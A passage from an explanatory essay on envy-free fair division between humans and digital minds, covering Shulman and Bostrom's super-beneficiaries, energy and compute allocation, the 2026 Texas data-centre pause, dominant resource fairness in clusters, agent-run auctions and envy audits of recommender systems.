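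Varian tried to identify the worst-off without such a scale. According to Thomson, Varian counted a party as worst-off if nobody envies it, and took improving its position to mean reducing the number of parties it envies. In the land and compute case nobody envies anybody, so all 1,010 parties count as worst-off and none needs help.

Endriss also describes three measures that use numbers for how well off each party is. The first adds the numbers, the second multiplies them, and the third raises the worst-off party as far as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. The first and third need a common scale, while the second gives the same ranking if one party's numbers are all multiplied by ten. But when neither party can use the other's resources, the best division by all three measures gives the land to the humans and the compute to the digital minds, because no other division would make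 either party better off. On a common scale, the digital minds would be worse off than the humans, but this would not change the best division, which also passes the envy test.

The two views are closer on the division than they seem. The second is right that the lives may be very unequal, and the first is right that moving land or compute between the groups would not make them more equal. The inequality matters for decisions made before the division, such as how many digital minds to run. If there had been 500, each would have had the 0.2 units it needs. Whoever started 1,000 of them on hardware that can keep only 500 running may have wronged them, and dividing the land differently would not correct that.

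### Minds that gain more from the same resources

The argument for a common yardstick usually starts from the claim that some parties are much worse off than others, but it can also start from the claim that some would gain much more. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital minds could become "super-beneficiaries", superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

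Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways a digital mind could get more well-being than a human from the same resources. The least speculative is that it could need less energy. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, they write, there would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy is scarce. Faster hardware could also let a digital mind live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Designers could remove the boredom and tolerance that reduce human pleasure, or make minds with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. Some of these methods would increase well-being only according to particular theories of it, but Shulman and Bostrom think at least one of the nine would probably work.

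A simple utilitarian view, they say, would imply transferring everything to the super-beneficiaries and letting humanity die out once it is no longer useful. In the pure case, even this view leaves the humans all 100 hectares, because digital minds get no well-being from land, however efficiently they get it from compute. The argument for taking resources from humans applies only where humans and digital minds can both use the same resource, and there it is strong.

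Humans and digital minds can both use money. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income that governments pay to both. Digital minds can copy themselves quickly, so an equal payment would have to fall towards what a digital mind needs to survive, which may be far below what a human needs. This income would pass the envy test at any level, because everybody would receive the same sum. This reverses the earlier example, since the humans would be destitute and the digital minds comfortable. If governments instead tried to give everyone an equal benefit per dollar, they would pay for a year of a digital mind's life before a day of a human's.

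A critic working for the consultancy Arb Research disputes this in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Many welfare states pay disabled people benefits that other people do not get, and few people consider this unfair. If humans need more than digital minds to survive, paying humans more need not be unjust discrimination. This is a good reply to the claim that non-discrimination requires equal payments. It also counts against the envy test, because any digital mind that wants money would prefer the human's larger payment to its own. Anyone who thinks the larger payment is fair must either give up the test here or count a human's need for food as part of her bundle.

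The critic also distinguishes how much well-being a population produces from how efficiently each member uses resources. Shulman and Bostrom include rapid copying among the routes to super-beneficiary status, but a huge population of digital minds could produce most of the world's well-being even if none of them used resources more efficiently than a human does. Similarly, the compute is worth a hundred times as much as the land because there are a hundred times as many digital minds. The difference in value doesn't show that a digital mind gets more out of its share than a human does.

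As a compromise, Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of the resources that both groups want and humans 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian who wants to maximise total well-being would find this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves, because an economy run by digital minds would be so much richer than today's. The critic notes that they do not explain the 90 per cent figure. Presumably they assume that extra wealth matters less to people the richer they are. The critic adds that Bostrom had doubted this in an earlier paper, since a richer world might invent expensive new ways for humans to live very well. When the two groups want different resources, they need no compromise because each can have all of what it wants.

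### Comparing well-being across kinds of mind

All of these arguments require a way to compare how much a digital mind gains with how much a human gains. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that this is difficult for theories of well-being based on preferences, because the strength of a preference has meaning only relative to the same party's other preferences. If we multiply all the numbers that represent a digital mind's preferences by a thousand, its choices stay the same, so we cannot tell from its choices which set of numbers to compare with a human's. One solution is to give every party the same total weight, but then a thermostat, if it counts as having preferences at all, might weigh as much as a person.

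Pleasure and pain are not obviously easier to compare. The critic doubts that conscious minds can differ in their maximum intensity of pleasure, and thinks that treating every mind's peak as equal is one of the best ways to make comparisons possible. In a comment under *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a reader objected that minds may differ in the ratio of their worst suffering to their greatest pleasure. If one mind's worst suffering is 20 times as intense as its greatest pleasure, and another's is 40 times as intense, no scale can equate both their best and their worst states. The critic agreed that the simple version of the proposal probably fails for this reason.

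The same reader thought that some comparisons should still be possible. Two identical brains in the same state presumably feel the same. If someone copies a human brain and makes its pain-causing neurons less sensitive, the copy probably feels less pain from the same signal. A series of small changes like this might lead from a human to a rather different digital mind, as long as every change shifts the intensity in the same direction. If some changes raise the intensity and others lower it, there may be no fact about the overall result. A digital mind that began as a copy of a human brain would then be much easier to compare with a human than one engineers designed from scratch.

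The example of the destitute digital minds requires only the judgment that a party with too little to go on existing is worse off than one with plenty, whatever their pleasures are like. That takes much less than a full scale for comparing welfare, but even this judgment is less straightforward for a digital mind than for a human. If somebody has saved its state and can restart it when more compute becomes available, a digital mind that stops running may not have died, and it is unclear how much it has lost by waiting.

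## Energy that can be turned into food or into compute

In the earlier example, land and compute were separate stocks. Suppose instead that there are 100 units of energy to divide between one human and one digital mind, and that anyone can turn a unit of energy into either one unit of food or one unit of compute. The human now values only food, and the digital mind still values only compute. Energy is then a common input, a resource that can be turned into what either side values.

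Suppose the divider turns one unit of energy into food for the human and 99 units into compute for the digital mind. Neither would swap, because neither can use the other's share, so the division passes the envy test. If he had instead handed out the energy in the same proportions, the human would have envied the digital mind, because she could have turned its 99 units into 99 units of food. Both methods end with the same food and compute, and the results differ only because the envy test is applied after the conversion in the first case and before it in the second.

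### Before and after the conversion

Let the human's share be x units of energy and the digital mind's 100 − x. Before conversion, the human envies the digital mind if x is below 50, and the digital mind envies the human if x is above 50, so only an even split passes the envy test. After conversion, every value of x passes. Requiring efficiency doesn't rule out any of these divisions, because giving one party more energy for food or compute always leaves less for the other.

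The later test is so lenient because nobody can turn compute back into food. Suppose a party could recover a fraction r of either good as the other. A human with f units of food could get rc units out of a digital mind's c units of compute. She does not envy it if rc ≤ f, and it does not envy her if rf ≤ c. Together these give

r ≤ c/f ≤ 1/r.

If r is zero, any ratio of compute to food passes the envy test, and if r is one, only equal amounts pass. Between these values, a higher r allows less inequality. If r is one tenth, for example, an allocation passes only if neither party has more than ten times as much as the other.

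| Energy for the human / the digital mind | Test on energy | Test on finished goods, no recovery | Test on finished goods, one tenth recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 99 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 10 / 90 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 50 / 50 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 90 / 10 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 99 / 1 | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Irreversibly converting energy into compute turns the first failure into a pass without giving the human any more food. It also rewards converting before the division takes place. A digital mind, or a company that runs one, could hold 99 units of energy that it expects to lose in a fair division. If the test covers only finished goods, the holder can first turn the energy into running time, which the human can't use and so doesn't envy.

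Holcombe objects that the envy test judges only the outcome. The energy example supports him, since the outcome doesn't show who decided to make 99 units of compute. *Equity with Dedicated Factors* partly addresses this by counting each party's influence over how inputs are allocated as part of fairness. Its condition, opportunity-envy-freedom, is always compatible with efficiency when there are two consumers, but not always when there are more.

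Testing the inputs at a single moment can also mislead. Suppose both parties start with 50 units of energy, and by June the human has eaten all her food while the digital mind still has 30 units in reserve. She would now prefer its holdings, although the division was equal. Dworkin avoids this problem by comparing the parties over time, which includes what each has already used. This also lets a divider make up for an earlier inequality. If the digital mind gets 99 of 100 units this year and the human gets 99 of 100 next year, each will have had 100 in all, but the human would have to survive the first year on one unit of food.

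### Selling compute to buy land

Trade is a second way of converting one good into another. Take again the ten humans with 10 hectares each and the thousand digital minds with 0.1 units of compute each, and suppose someone outside the group would give 20 hectares for 0.1 units of compute. Each human would then prefer a digital mind's compute to her own land, because she could trade it for twice as much land. The division now fails the envy test, although nobody's holdings or tastes have changed.

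The buyer of the compute has to come from outside the group. Humans own all the land within the group, and none of them would trade land for compute unless she could resell the compute to someone who wanted it.

Suppose one unit of compute exchanges for q hectares in either direction. A human with h hectares does not envy a digital mind with c units if qc ≤ h. The digital mind does not envy her if h/q ≤ c. Both conditions hold only when the two bundles have the same market value, qc = h. Resale without fees at a fixed price therefore makes the test as demanding as an equal-budget division. If sellers lose 10 per cent to fees, one bundle can be worth up to about 11 per cent more than the other without causing envy. If they lose 99 per cent, it can be worth up to a hundred times as much.

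A law against reselling compute would therefore make the division pass the envy test again. But the human would still have 10 hectares and would have lost only the chance to gain from a swap, so the law does not seem to make the division fairer.

However, her envy doesn't show that the digital mind is living well. It could get the 20 hectares only by selling all its compute, and then it would stop running. To make one human's bundle and one digital mind's equal in value, the digital mind would have to give up 0.025 units of compute, worth five hectares, leaving each with the equivalent of 15 hectares. If the digital mind needs all 0.1 units to keep running, this transfer would also stop it.

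### Comparing what each party could have chosen

The result depends heavily on when the divider applies the test, so one might compare what the parties could have had rather than what they ended up with. Thomson describes three ways to do this.

The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm suggested in 1973 that everyone choose from the same set of bundles. This rules out envy for the same reason that equal budgets do. In the energy example, the set could contain every mixture of food and compute that adds up to 50 units of energy. Whatever the two parties choose, they use at most 100 units between them.

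A set of bundles to offer both parties is harder to find when nobody can convert one resource into another. A choice between 100 hectares of land and 100 units of compute works for a human and a digital mind, but two humans would both choose the land. Thomson points out that this difficulty is general, because the bundles people choose from a fixed set need not add up to what is available. The divider usually has to know their preferences before choosing the set.

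Varian's 1976 version compares budgets. It starts from an efficient division and finds prices at which each party would choose to keep what it has. A party's opportunities are all the bundles that cost no more than its own. In the energy example, food and compute must have the same price, because otherwise people would turn all the energy into whichever was more expensive. If that price is 1 per unit, a human with one unit of food has a budget of 1 and a digital mind with 99 units of compute has a budget of 99. Their opportunities are therefore unequal even after the energy has been converted.

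Comparing budgets requires some way to fix the prices. Suppose a human has 100 hectares of land, a digital mind has one unit of compute, and nobody can convert or sell either good. The human would keep her land at any prices above zero, and the digital mind would keep its compute. If a unit of compute costs as much as 100 hectares, the two budgets are equal. If it costs as much as one hectare, the human's budget is a hundred times larger. Nothing about the parties or their goods gives a reason to choose one price over the other, so comparing budgets cannot make the envy test work in this case.

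Thomson's 1994 proposal allows parties to have different sets of options. A division passes if no party prefers any bundle in its own set or anyone else's to the one it has. The human won't mind if the digital mind can choose among a thousand kinds of chip. But if it could have turned its 99 units of energy into food, its set contains a bundle that she would much rather have, so the division fails.

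### Different conversion rates and different needs

Suppose a unit of energy makes one unit of food or ten of compute. If each gets 50 units of energy, the human turns hers into 50 units of food and the digital mind turns its share into 500 units of compute. Both had the same options, so the division passes every version of the test. The human could have had the 500 units of compute but didn't want them, which answers the complaint she might make that the digital mind gets more from the same energy.

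The case is different if the conversion rate depends on who does the converting. Suppose the human's equipment wastes nine tenths of the energy she puts into it, whichever good she makes, while the digital mind's wastes nothing. Equal shares of energy then give her five units of food and the digital mind 50 of compute. She does not envy its energy, but she envies its options because she could have made 50 units of food with its equipment. The remedy is to count the equipment as part of each bundle and divide that too.

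Nobody can divide up a skill in this way. Differences in skill also cause the conflict that Pazner and Schmeidler found between efficiency and freedom from envy. Varian's 1974 paper offered two ways round it, which Thomson also sets out. Under the first, one party's envy of another counts only if she would still prefer the other's bundle after doing as much work as she would need to produce the other's output. Suppose a digital mind produces in eight hours what would take a human eighty. She cannot work eighty hours in a day, so her envy never counts and the division passes, which seems to be another trivial pass. Thomson objects that the adjustment lets productive parties keep all the benefits of their talents, which may be fair if they earned them through training but is harder to defend if they were born with them. The objection seems to apply to a digital mind, since engineers would have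 given it most of its abilities.

The second way is to divide everything equally, including everybody's time, and then let people trade. The human would start with half of the digital mind's working hours and the digital mind with half of hers. The more productive party's hours cost more, so it pays more to buy back its own free time. Archibald and Donaldson, also cited by Thomson, proposed a compromise in 1979 in which each person owns a fixed fraction of their own time and an equal share of everyone's remaining time, though someone still has to choose the fraction.

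Equal inputs can also support very unequal lives. In Shulman and Bostrom's energy example, the energy that supports a human for one month would run a digital mind for ten years. If both received the same amount of energy, neither would envy the other's share. The digital mind's advantage comes from how it is built, which the envy test does not count as part of its share.

Now suppose the human needs 60 of the 100 units to live and the digital mind needs 20 to keep running. An even split starves the human. Both survive only if she gets between 60 and 80 units, but then the digital mind prefers her share to its own if it wants to run longer, so all of these divisions fail the test on energy. They all pass the test on finished goods, but so does the division that leaves her with one unit.

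### What data centres use

A digital mind would presumably run in a data centre, so what data centres use today is some guide to whether humans and digital minds would need the same things. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and projects that they will use about 950 in 2030. Its later *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects 1,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

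Those totals are still a small share of the world's electricity, which the IEA estimates at 1.5 per cent in 2025 and about 3 per cent in 2030. But they are growing much faster than total demand. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) reports that data centre use rose 17 per cent in one year, while electricity demand as a whole rose 3 per cent.

The demand is also concentrated in particular places. According to the IEA, a large 100-megawatt AI data centre uses as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households, and the largest one under construction could use as much as 2 million households. The largest announced by 2025 could use as much as 5 million, according to an IEA (2025) presentation. A town near such a site may therefore face a serious shortage of grid capacity while the world as a whole has plenty.

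The energy example fixed the supply at 100 units. In reality suppliers can build more, but not quickly. According to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*, renewable projects generally take one to five years, and transmission lines can take three to five times as long. TechRadar also reports that the IEA found no consistent link between data-centre growth and higher electricity prices. Where a grid has spare capacity and data-centre operators pay their own costs, other customers may benefit. Households are more likely to lose when suppliers have to build new lines and power stations and spread the cost across everyone's bills.

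Chips come closer than energy to being a resource that only digital minds need, since households have no use for AI processors. But Asianet Newsable reports that the IEA expects shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment to last for years, and people also need memory chips for their phones and transformers for their electricity supply.

Water and land matter mostly in particular places too, and figures for water can be hard to get. Some data centres in Texas did not answer a state survey of their water and power use, and the governor gave this as a reason for ordering an audit (letter from the Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). Residents also object to noise, light and how close the buildings are to their homes, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, so they are competing with data centres for particular pieces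 of land.

### The Texas pause

Texas has a well-documented dispute over a common input. In August 2026, its main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had requests for new connections totalling more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record peak demand. About 90 per cent of that was for data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

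In June, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to protect households from the cost of connecting data centres. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026) quotes him as saying that data centres must not "drain water needed for our communities". On 3 August he ordered the audit, which covers their power, water, cooling, tax breaks and effects on neighbours. ERCOT responded the same day by pausing its first group study of large power users and stopped approving power connections for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. In September, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026), Abbott ordered a separate audit of data centres' water use and then a halt to their environmental permits.

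The state had resumed environmental permits by 16 November, but there was no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the other pause, on grid connections, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95 per cent of the projects in the audit had responded by 3 December. ERCOT had asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their individual answers, and only six had said they were open to it. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December, and the Public Utility Commission was due to discuss it on 17 December. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January 2027, has promised a moratorium on data centres.

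The 474-gigawatt figure overstates the competition, because many of these projects will never be built. The commission's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". According to National Law Review, when ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it excluded 373 projects from the group study and conditionally placed 204, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier. Even 66.4 gigawatts is nearly three quarters of the record peak.

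Most residents would not want a data centre's racks of chips, so a division judged on the chips would pass the envy test. But many would want the electricity or water that the data centre uses. Texas stepped in before the electricity was used, when it could still refuse a connection. Nobody can turn a data centre's past computing back into electricity for homes, but the state can still decide who gets the next year's power.

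These data centres serve human customers, so the Texas dispute is between groups of people. This also undermines the other half of the assumption, that humans have no use for compute. People pay for compute, so someone who received a digital mind's running time could probably sell it if the law allowed.

The claim that the two sides need different things therefore holds today for food and specialised chips, but not for the electricity that both depend on. Whether it holds for water and land depends on the site. Data centres that build their own power stations and reuse their own water come closer to having separate needs, and the Texas audit examines how many do this. But they still need gas turbines, which are in short supply, and fuel that other power stations could have used.

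## Computer systems that already apply the test

Users' programs in a data centre compete for processors and memory, and some need far more of one than the other. Computer scientists have therefore had to decide what an equal share is when people want different things, and several use the envy test as one standard. The parties in their work are people, firms and the software acting for them, not digital minds with interests of their own. But a digital mind would need the same resources, and the arithmetic is the same whoever the parties are.

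### Equal shares of processors and memory

A cluster is a group of linked computers that many users share. If they share only one resource, such as processor time, the usual rule is to divide it equally, except that anyone who wants less than an equal share gets only what they want and the others split the rest. Three users get a third each, but if one wants only a fifth, the other two get two fifths each.

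This rule does not cover tasks that need several resources in different proportions. For these, *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes comparing users by their dominant shares. A user's dominant resource is the one she holds the largest fraction of, and that fraction is her dominant share. If she has 2 of a cluster's 10 processors and 1 of its 4 gigabytes (GB) of memory, she has a fifth of the processors and a quarter of the memory, so her dominant share is a quarter. The scheduler raises all users' dominant shares together until a resource runs out.

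One example has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of Mia's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of Paul's needs 3 processors and 1 GB.

1. One of Mia's tasks takes 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is her dominant resource. One of Paul's takes 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so processors are his.
2. If Mia runs y tasks and Paul runs z, equal dominant shares require 2y/9 = z/3, so z = 2y/3.
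3. Together they use y + 3z = 3y processors. There are 9, so y is at most 3.
4. They use 4y + z = 14y/3 GB. There are 18, so y is at most about 3.9.

The processors run out first, when Mia is running three tasks and Paul is running two. She has 3 processors and 12 GB of memory, and he has 6 processors and 2 GB, which is the allocation Ghodsi and colleagues give. Each has two thirds of their dominant resource, which is memory for Mia and processors for Paul. The remaining 4 GB of memory is idle because no processors are left to use it.

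Neither would swap, since Mia could run only half a task on Paul's bundle and Paul could run only one on hers. This pass is not trivial, because Paul would be indifferent to swapping if Mia's bundle were twice as large, and Mia would be indifferent if Paul's were six times as large. These factors are finite because both of them need some of every resource.

Mia and Paul also do better than they would with half the cluster each, which would run 2.25 of her tasks or 1.5 of his. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015) point out in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* that the rule is Pazner and Schmeidler's egalitarian-equivalence, applied to users who want resources in fixed proportions. The reference bundle here is two thirds of the cluster, 6 processors and 12 GB, which would run three of Mia's tasks or two of Paul's.

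Ghodsi and colleagues also considered giving everyone equal budgets and letting them trade, which is close to Dworkin's auction. Their conference slides, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, compare this method with DRF on the same cluster. With equal budgets, Mia gets 91 per cent of the memory and Paul gets 55 per cent of the processors, enough for about 4.1 of her tasks and 1.6 of his. All the resources are used, and neither envies the other. But Paul can gain by falsely claiming that each of his tasks needs 2 GB instead of 1. His share of the processors then rises to 60 per cent, and he can run 1.8 tasks.

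Under dominant resource fairness, users never gain by lying. This matters because in the envy test each party judges the bundles by its own values, so the divider has to find out what those values are. Real users do lie about them. According to the slides, a search company offered dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy enough, and some users ran programs that did nothing but loop to keep the machines busy.

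The slides also describe a rule that passes the envy test but can leave a user worse off than an equal split of the machines would. It adds up each user's fractions of all the resources and makes the totals equal. Suppose a cluster has 70 processors and 70 GB of memory, one user's tasks each need 2 processors and 2 GB, and the other's each need 1 processor and 2 GB. The rule gives the first user 30 processors and 30 GB, enough for 15 tasks, and the second user 20 processors and 40 GB, enough for 20. Neither would want to swap, but the first user has only 43 per cent of each resource and could run more tasks with half the machines.

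Ghodsi and colleagues tested their rule on rented machines in Amazon's cloud. Two users each had a dominant share of about 70 per cent when one mainly needed memory and the other mainly needed processors, but only about 50 per cent when both mainly needed processors. Users who need different resources can each have more, and the rule allows this without comparing the importance of their tasks.

### Users who need none of a resource

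Dominant shares are guaranteed to be equal only if every user needs some of every resource. Parkes and colleagues extended the rule to users who don't need every resource by running it in rounds. In each round, the remaining users' dominant shares rise together until a resource runs out. Users who need that resource then stop, and the others continue with what is left.

The resulting allocation is provably efficient and envy-free, everyone does at least as well as with an equal split, and no group can lie in a way that makes all its members better off. The proof of envy-freeness relies on the test being passed trivially. If Paul is still receiving resources after Mia has stopped, he must need none of the resource that ran out and stopped her. His bundle therefore contains none of it, so Mia could not run a single task on his bundle, however large it grew.

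In the earlier example, 10 humans and 1,000 digital minds divide 100 hectares of land and 100 units of compute. In the first round, the rule raises each dominant share to 0.1 per cent, which gives each human 0.1 hectares and each digital mind 0.1 units. This uses up the compute and leaves 99 hectares. In the second round, only the humans take part, and each gets another 9.9 hectares. The result matches the efficient division, with 10 hectares per human and 0.1 units per digital mind.

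This is very unequal by the rule's own measure, since a human has 10 per cent of the resource she cares about and a digital mind has 0.1 per cent. Parkes and colleagues acknowledge that dominant shares may end up unequal. The gap comes entirely from the second round. Stopping after the first would keep the shares equal but leave 99 hectares idle, as the stricter form of egalitarian-equivalence did.

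The outcome is very different if the humans need even a little compute. Suppose each hectare takes 0.0001 units to farm, perhaps to control the irrigation. Everybody now needs compute, so the allocation ends when it runs out, with no second round. Each human gets about 0.1 hectares instead of 10. To farm all the land, the ten humans would need 0.01 units between them, a ten-thousandth of the supply. In an equal-budget market, they would buy this compute and farm 10 hectares each, while each digital mind would give up 0.00001 units out of its 0.1. Both divisions pass the envy test, although one gives the humans a hundred times as much land.

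The rule is so rigid here because it treats a percentage of the land as equal to the same percentage of the compute, regardless of what either group gets out of its share. A thousand digital minds can each have only a thousandth of the compute, so as long as the humans need any compute, the rule limits each human to a thousandth of the land.

It also ignores thresholds, such as the 0.2 units that a digital mind may need to keep running. Parkes and colleagues study the equivalent problem in a computer cluster, where a task that needs two processors cannot run on one. Efficiency and freedom from envy can then conflict, so the researchers weaken the envy test. A user passes if she would not prefer another user's bundle without the resources needed for one of her own tasks.

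For a user with hundreds of tasks, having one fewer than another user matters little. But suppose 500 digital minds get 0.2 units each, and the other 500 get nothing and are switched off. This division passes the weakened test, because removing 0.2 units from a running mind's bundle leaves nothing to envy.

Parkes and colleagues also let users have different entitlements, according to how much each contributed to the cluster. A user then compares her bundle with a scaled version of her neighbour's, so someone who contributed half as much as her neighbour compares hers with half of the neighbour's bundle. If she contributed none of a resource she needs, every division passes the test for her, and she can claim only what the others leave. A digital mind would presumably own nothing at first, so under this version its owner's contribution would determine its entitlement before the test was applied.

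### Agents that bid for their users

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use Dworkin's auction directly in *Virtual Agent Economies*, a proposal from Google DeepMind. They expect AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to buy from and negotiate with one another on behalf of their users. Some users will have much better agents than others. To offset this, every user would receive the same amount of a special virtual currency. The agents, which would not themselves be for sale, would use it to bid for shared resources such as computing power, private datasets and priority in the queue for running tasks.

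Tomašev and colleagues say the auction should satisfy the envy test, meaning no user should prefer another user's resources and unspent currency to their own. They also offer an alternative version, in which no agent acting for a user has such a preference. They treat the two versions as nearly equivalent, but the two can give different results.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have 100 credits, and a block of computing time and access to a medical dataset cost 60 each. Ben would rather have the dataset, but his agent misreads his preference and buys the computing time. Ann's agent buys the dataset. Ben envies Ann, but his agent does not envy Ann's agent, because it bought the bundle it judged better.

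Equal budgets rule out envy among those who do the choosing. Here the agents choose, so the test is almost sure to pass when it uses their estimates of what their users want. A pass means that each agent acted on its own estimate, which may be poor. If the estimate is wrong, the user may still prefer what another user received.

If we ask the users instead, they may not be able to compare the resources. Ben may have no idea whether he would prefer 40 priority slots or access to a dataset, but his agent can rank the two because it knows how it would use them. Ben could more easily judge what the agents achieved. But if Ann's agent has planned her a holiday near the beach and Ben dislikes beaches, he won't envy her holiday, whether or not his own agent did its job.

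Ben may also envy Ann's agent, which the test does not count as part of her bundle. If her agent can write a report with a quarter of the computing time that his needs, equal bundles give her four times as many reports. He does not want her computing time more than his own, so the division still passes the test. As with the human whose equipment wasted nine tenths of her energy, the advantage lies in what turns the resource into something useful.

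Tomašev and colleagues say that equal currency would make the outcome less dependent on who has the better agent, but they acknowledge that more capable agents may still bid more cleverly or use resources more efficiently. They write that an unfair competition is unlikely to have a fair outcome, and cite early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. The scheme also assumes that everyone takes part, so people who lack an agent or do not want one would need some other arrangement. Nobody has yet shown that agents understand their users well enough to make reasonable bids.

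Another difficulty is that users might be able to convert the virtual currency into ordinary money and back. Tomašev and colleagues raise this possibility and want regulators to stop it from defeating the currency's purpose. If rich users can buy credits freely, budgets that start equal will become unequal as soon as someone buys more.

The proposal treats an agent as its user's representative and has no separate budget for an agent with interests of its own. If an agent wanted running time for itself, it and its user would have to share one budget, and its satisfaction with a bundle would be poor evidence of the user's. To prevent one person from collecting several shares under false identities, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that whoever controls an agent might have to prove that they are a unique human being. This is a sensible precaution against fraud, and it also avoids the problem Shulman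 and Bostrom raised about digital minds that copy themselves to collect more payments. But it would exclude digital minds from the division altogether, and an envy test that compares only the human users would not detect that exclusion.

### Recommendations made for one person

A music or film service gives each user a list of suggestions, which can be treated as a bundle. Researchers began to audit these services with the envy test because the usual alternatives seemed worse. One checks whether different groups see the same items, but people may have different tastes. Another checks whether everyone is equally satisfied, but this requires comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

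*Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a service is fair if every user prefers their own recommendations to anyone else's, within a small tolerance. A service that gives each user the best possible list for them always passes, because no user would prefer someone else's. Equalising satisfaction, by contrast, would mean giving some users worse lists to match the satisfaction of those who can't be given good recommendations.

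Nobody knows how much a user would like a list of recommendations she has never seen, so the auditor sometimes shows her the list another user would have received and records how she responds. The auditor's algorithm keeps an upper and a lower estimate of how well each list does with her. It drops another user's list once even the upper estimate is not clearly better than her own, and it reports envy once the lower estimate for some list is higher than the upper estimate for hers. It also limits the number of trials so that the experiment does not spoil the service for her.

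Trying the other person's bundle addresses the problem of being unable to rank it, at least where the trial is easy and harmless. A person can listen to a stranger's playlist for an hour, for example, but has no way to try having a second copy of herself.

Other researchers adopted a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one item. Party i passes with respect to party j if there is an item g in j's bundle such that

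u_i(A_i) ≥ u_i(A_j without g).

The test is relaxed because indivisible items can make envy unavoidable, while a division that meets the weaker standard always exists. According to *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022), people can reach such a division by taking turns choosing. Whoever picks earlier never envies whoever picks later, and the later person's envy disappears if she ignores the other's first pick. *FairRec* (2020) applied the standard to recommendations by treating them as a stock of items to divide among users.

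The one item this test ignores can be worth a great deal. If one heir gets a house and the other a teapot, the division passes because the first heir would have nothing without the house. *Dividing Indivisible Items for the Benefit of All* (2025) notes that the heir with the teapot may still find this very unfair.

*Envy-Free but Still Unfair* (Aird, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither standard measures fairness when lists are personalised. Envy requires people to want at least some of the same things. If every user likes a different kind of music, a list that suits one user will appeal little to the others, so almost any set of lists will pass.

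Aird and colleagues support this with an invented example, not data from real users. A service has 99 users who like only blue items and one who likes only red items. Each user receives five items, and they compare three ways of choosing them. They measure the gap between the two groups in the fraction of items a user likes, and the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone does equally well and rises with inequality. The last column adds envy-freeness up to one item, which they do not work out for each case.

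| Recommendations | Liked by each blue user | Liked by the red user | Gap between groups | Gini | Who envies | Up to one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four blue and one red for everyone | 4 | 1 | 3/5 | 0.0075 | Nobody | Pass |
| Five blue for everyone | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | Nobody | Pass |
| Two liked and three disliked for each | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Everybody | Pass |

The red user who receives five blue items is in the same position as Dworkin's man who hates eggs and claret. In the last row, all users do equally badly and would gain by swapping with a user of the other colour. A blue user would get three blue items instead of two, so removing one of those three ends the envy. All three rows therefore meet the weaker standard, which does not distinguish the best-served red user from the worst-served.

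The example is less damaging to Do and colleagues than it looks, because an efficiency requirement would reject all three rows. In the first two rows everybody gets the same list, so nothing is personalised, and in the last row the service deliberately recommends things people dislike. Recommendations are not scarce in the way land is, so the service could show five blue items to each blue user and five red items to the red user. Everyone would then be fully satisfied, and nobody would envy anybody.

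But an auditor cannot easily check for efficiency without knowing what people like. The audit that Do and colleagues designed looks for better lists only among those the service gives to other users. If everyone gets five blue items, it will never find a list that the red user prefers. It would find the problem if a second red user had a better list. The method can therefore detect when a service treats one person worse than others with similar tastes, but it can miss a service that fails everyone with a certain taste. The 2025 argument leaves the mathematics of 2021 intact, but it undermines the claim by Do and colleagues that passing gives users a more compelling guarantee of their wellbeing.

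In *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (2026), Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues tested seven recommendation methods on four datasets of music, video and film choices. They held back part of the data and counted how many of each user's ten recommendations matched it. One user envies another if the other's list contains more matches for her than her own does.

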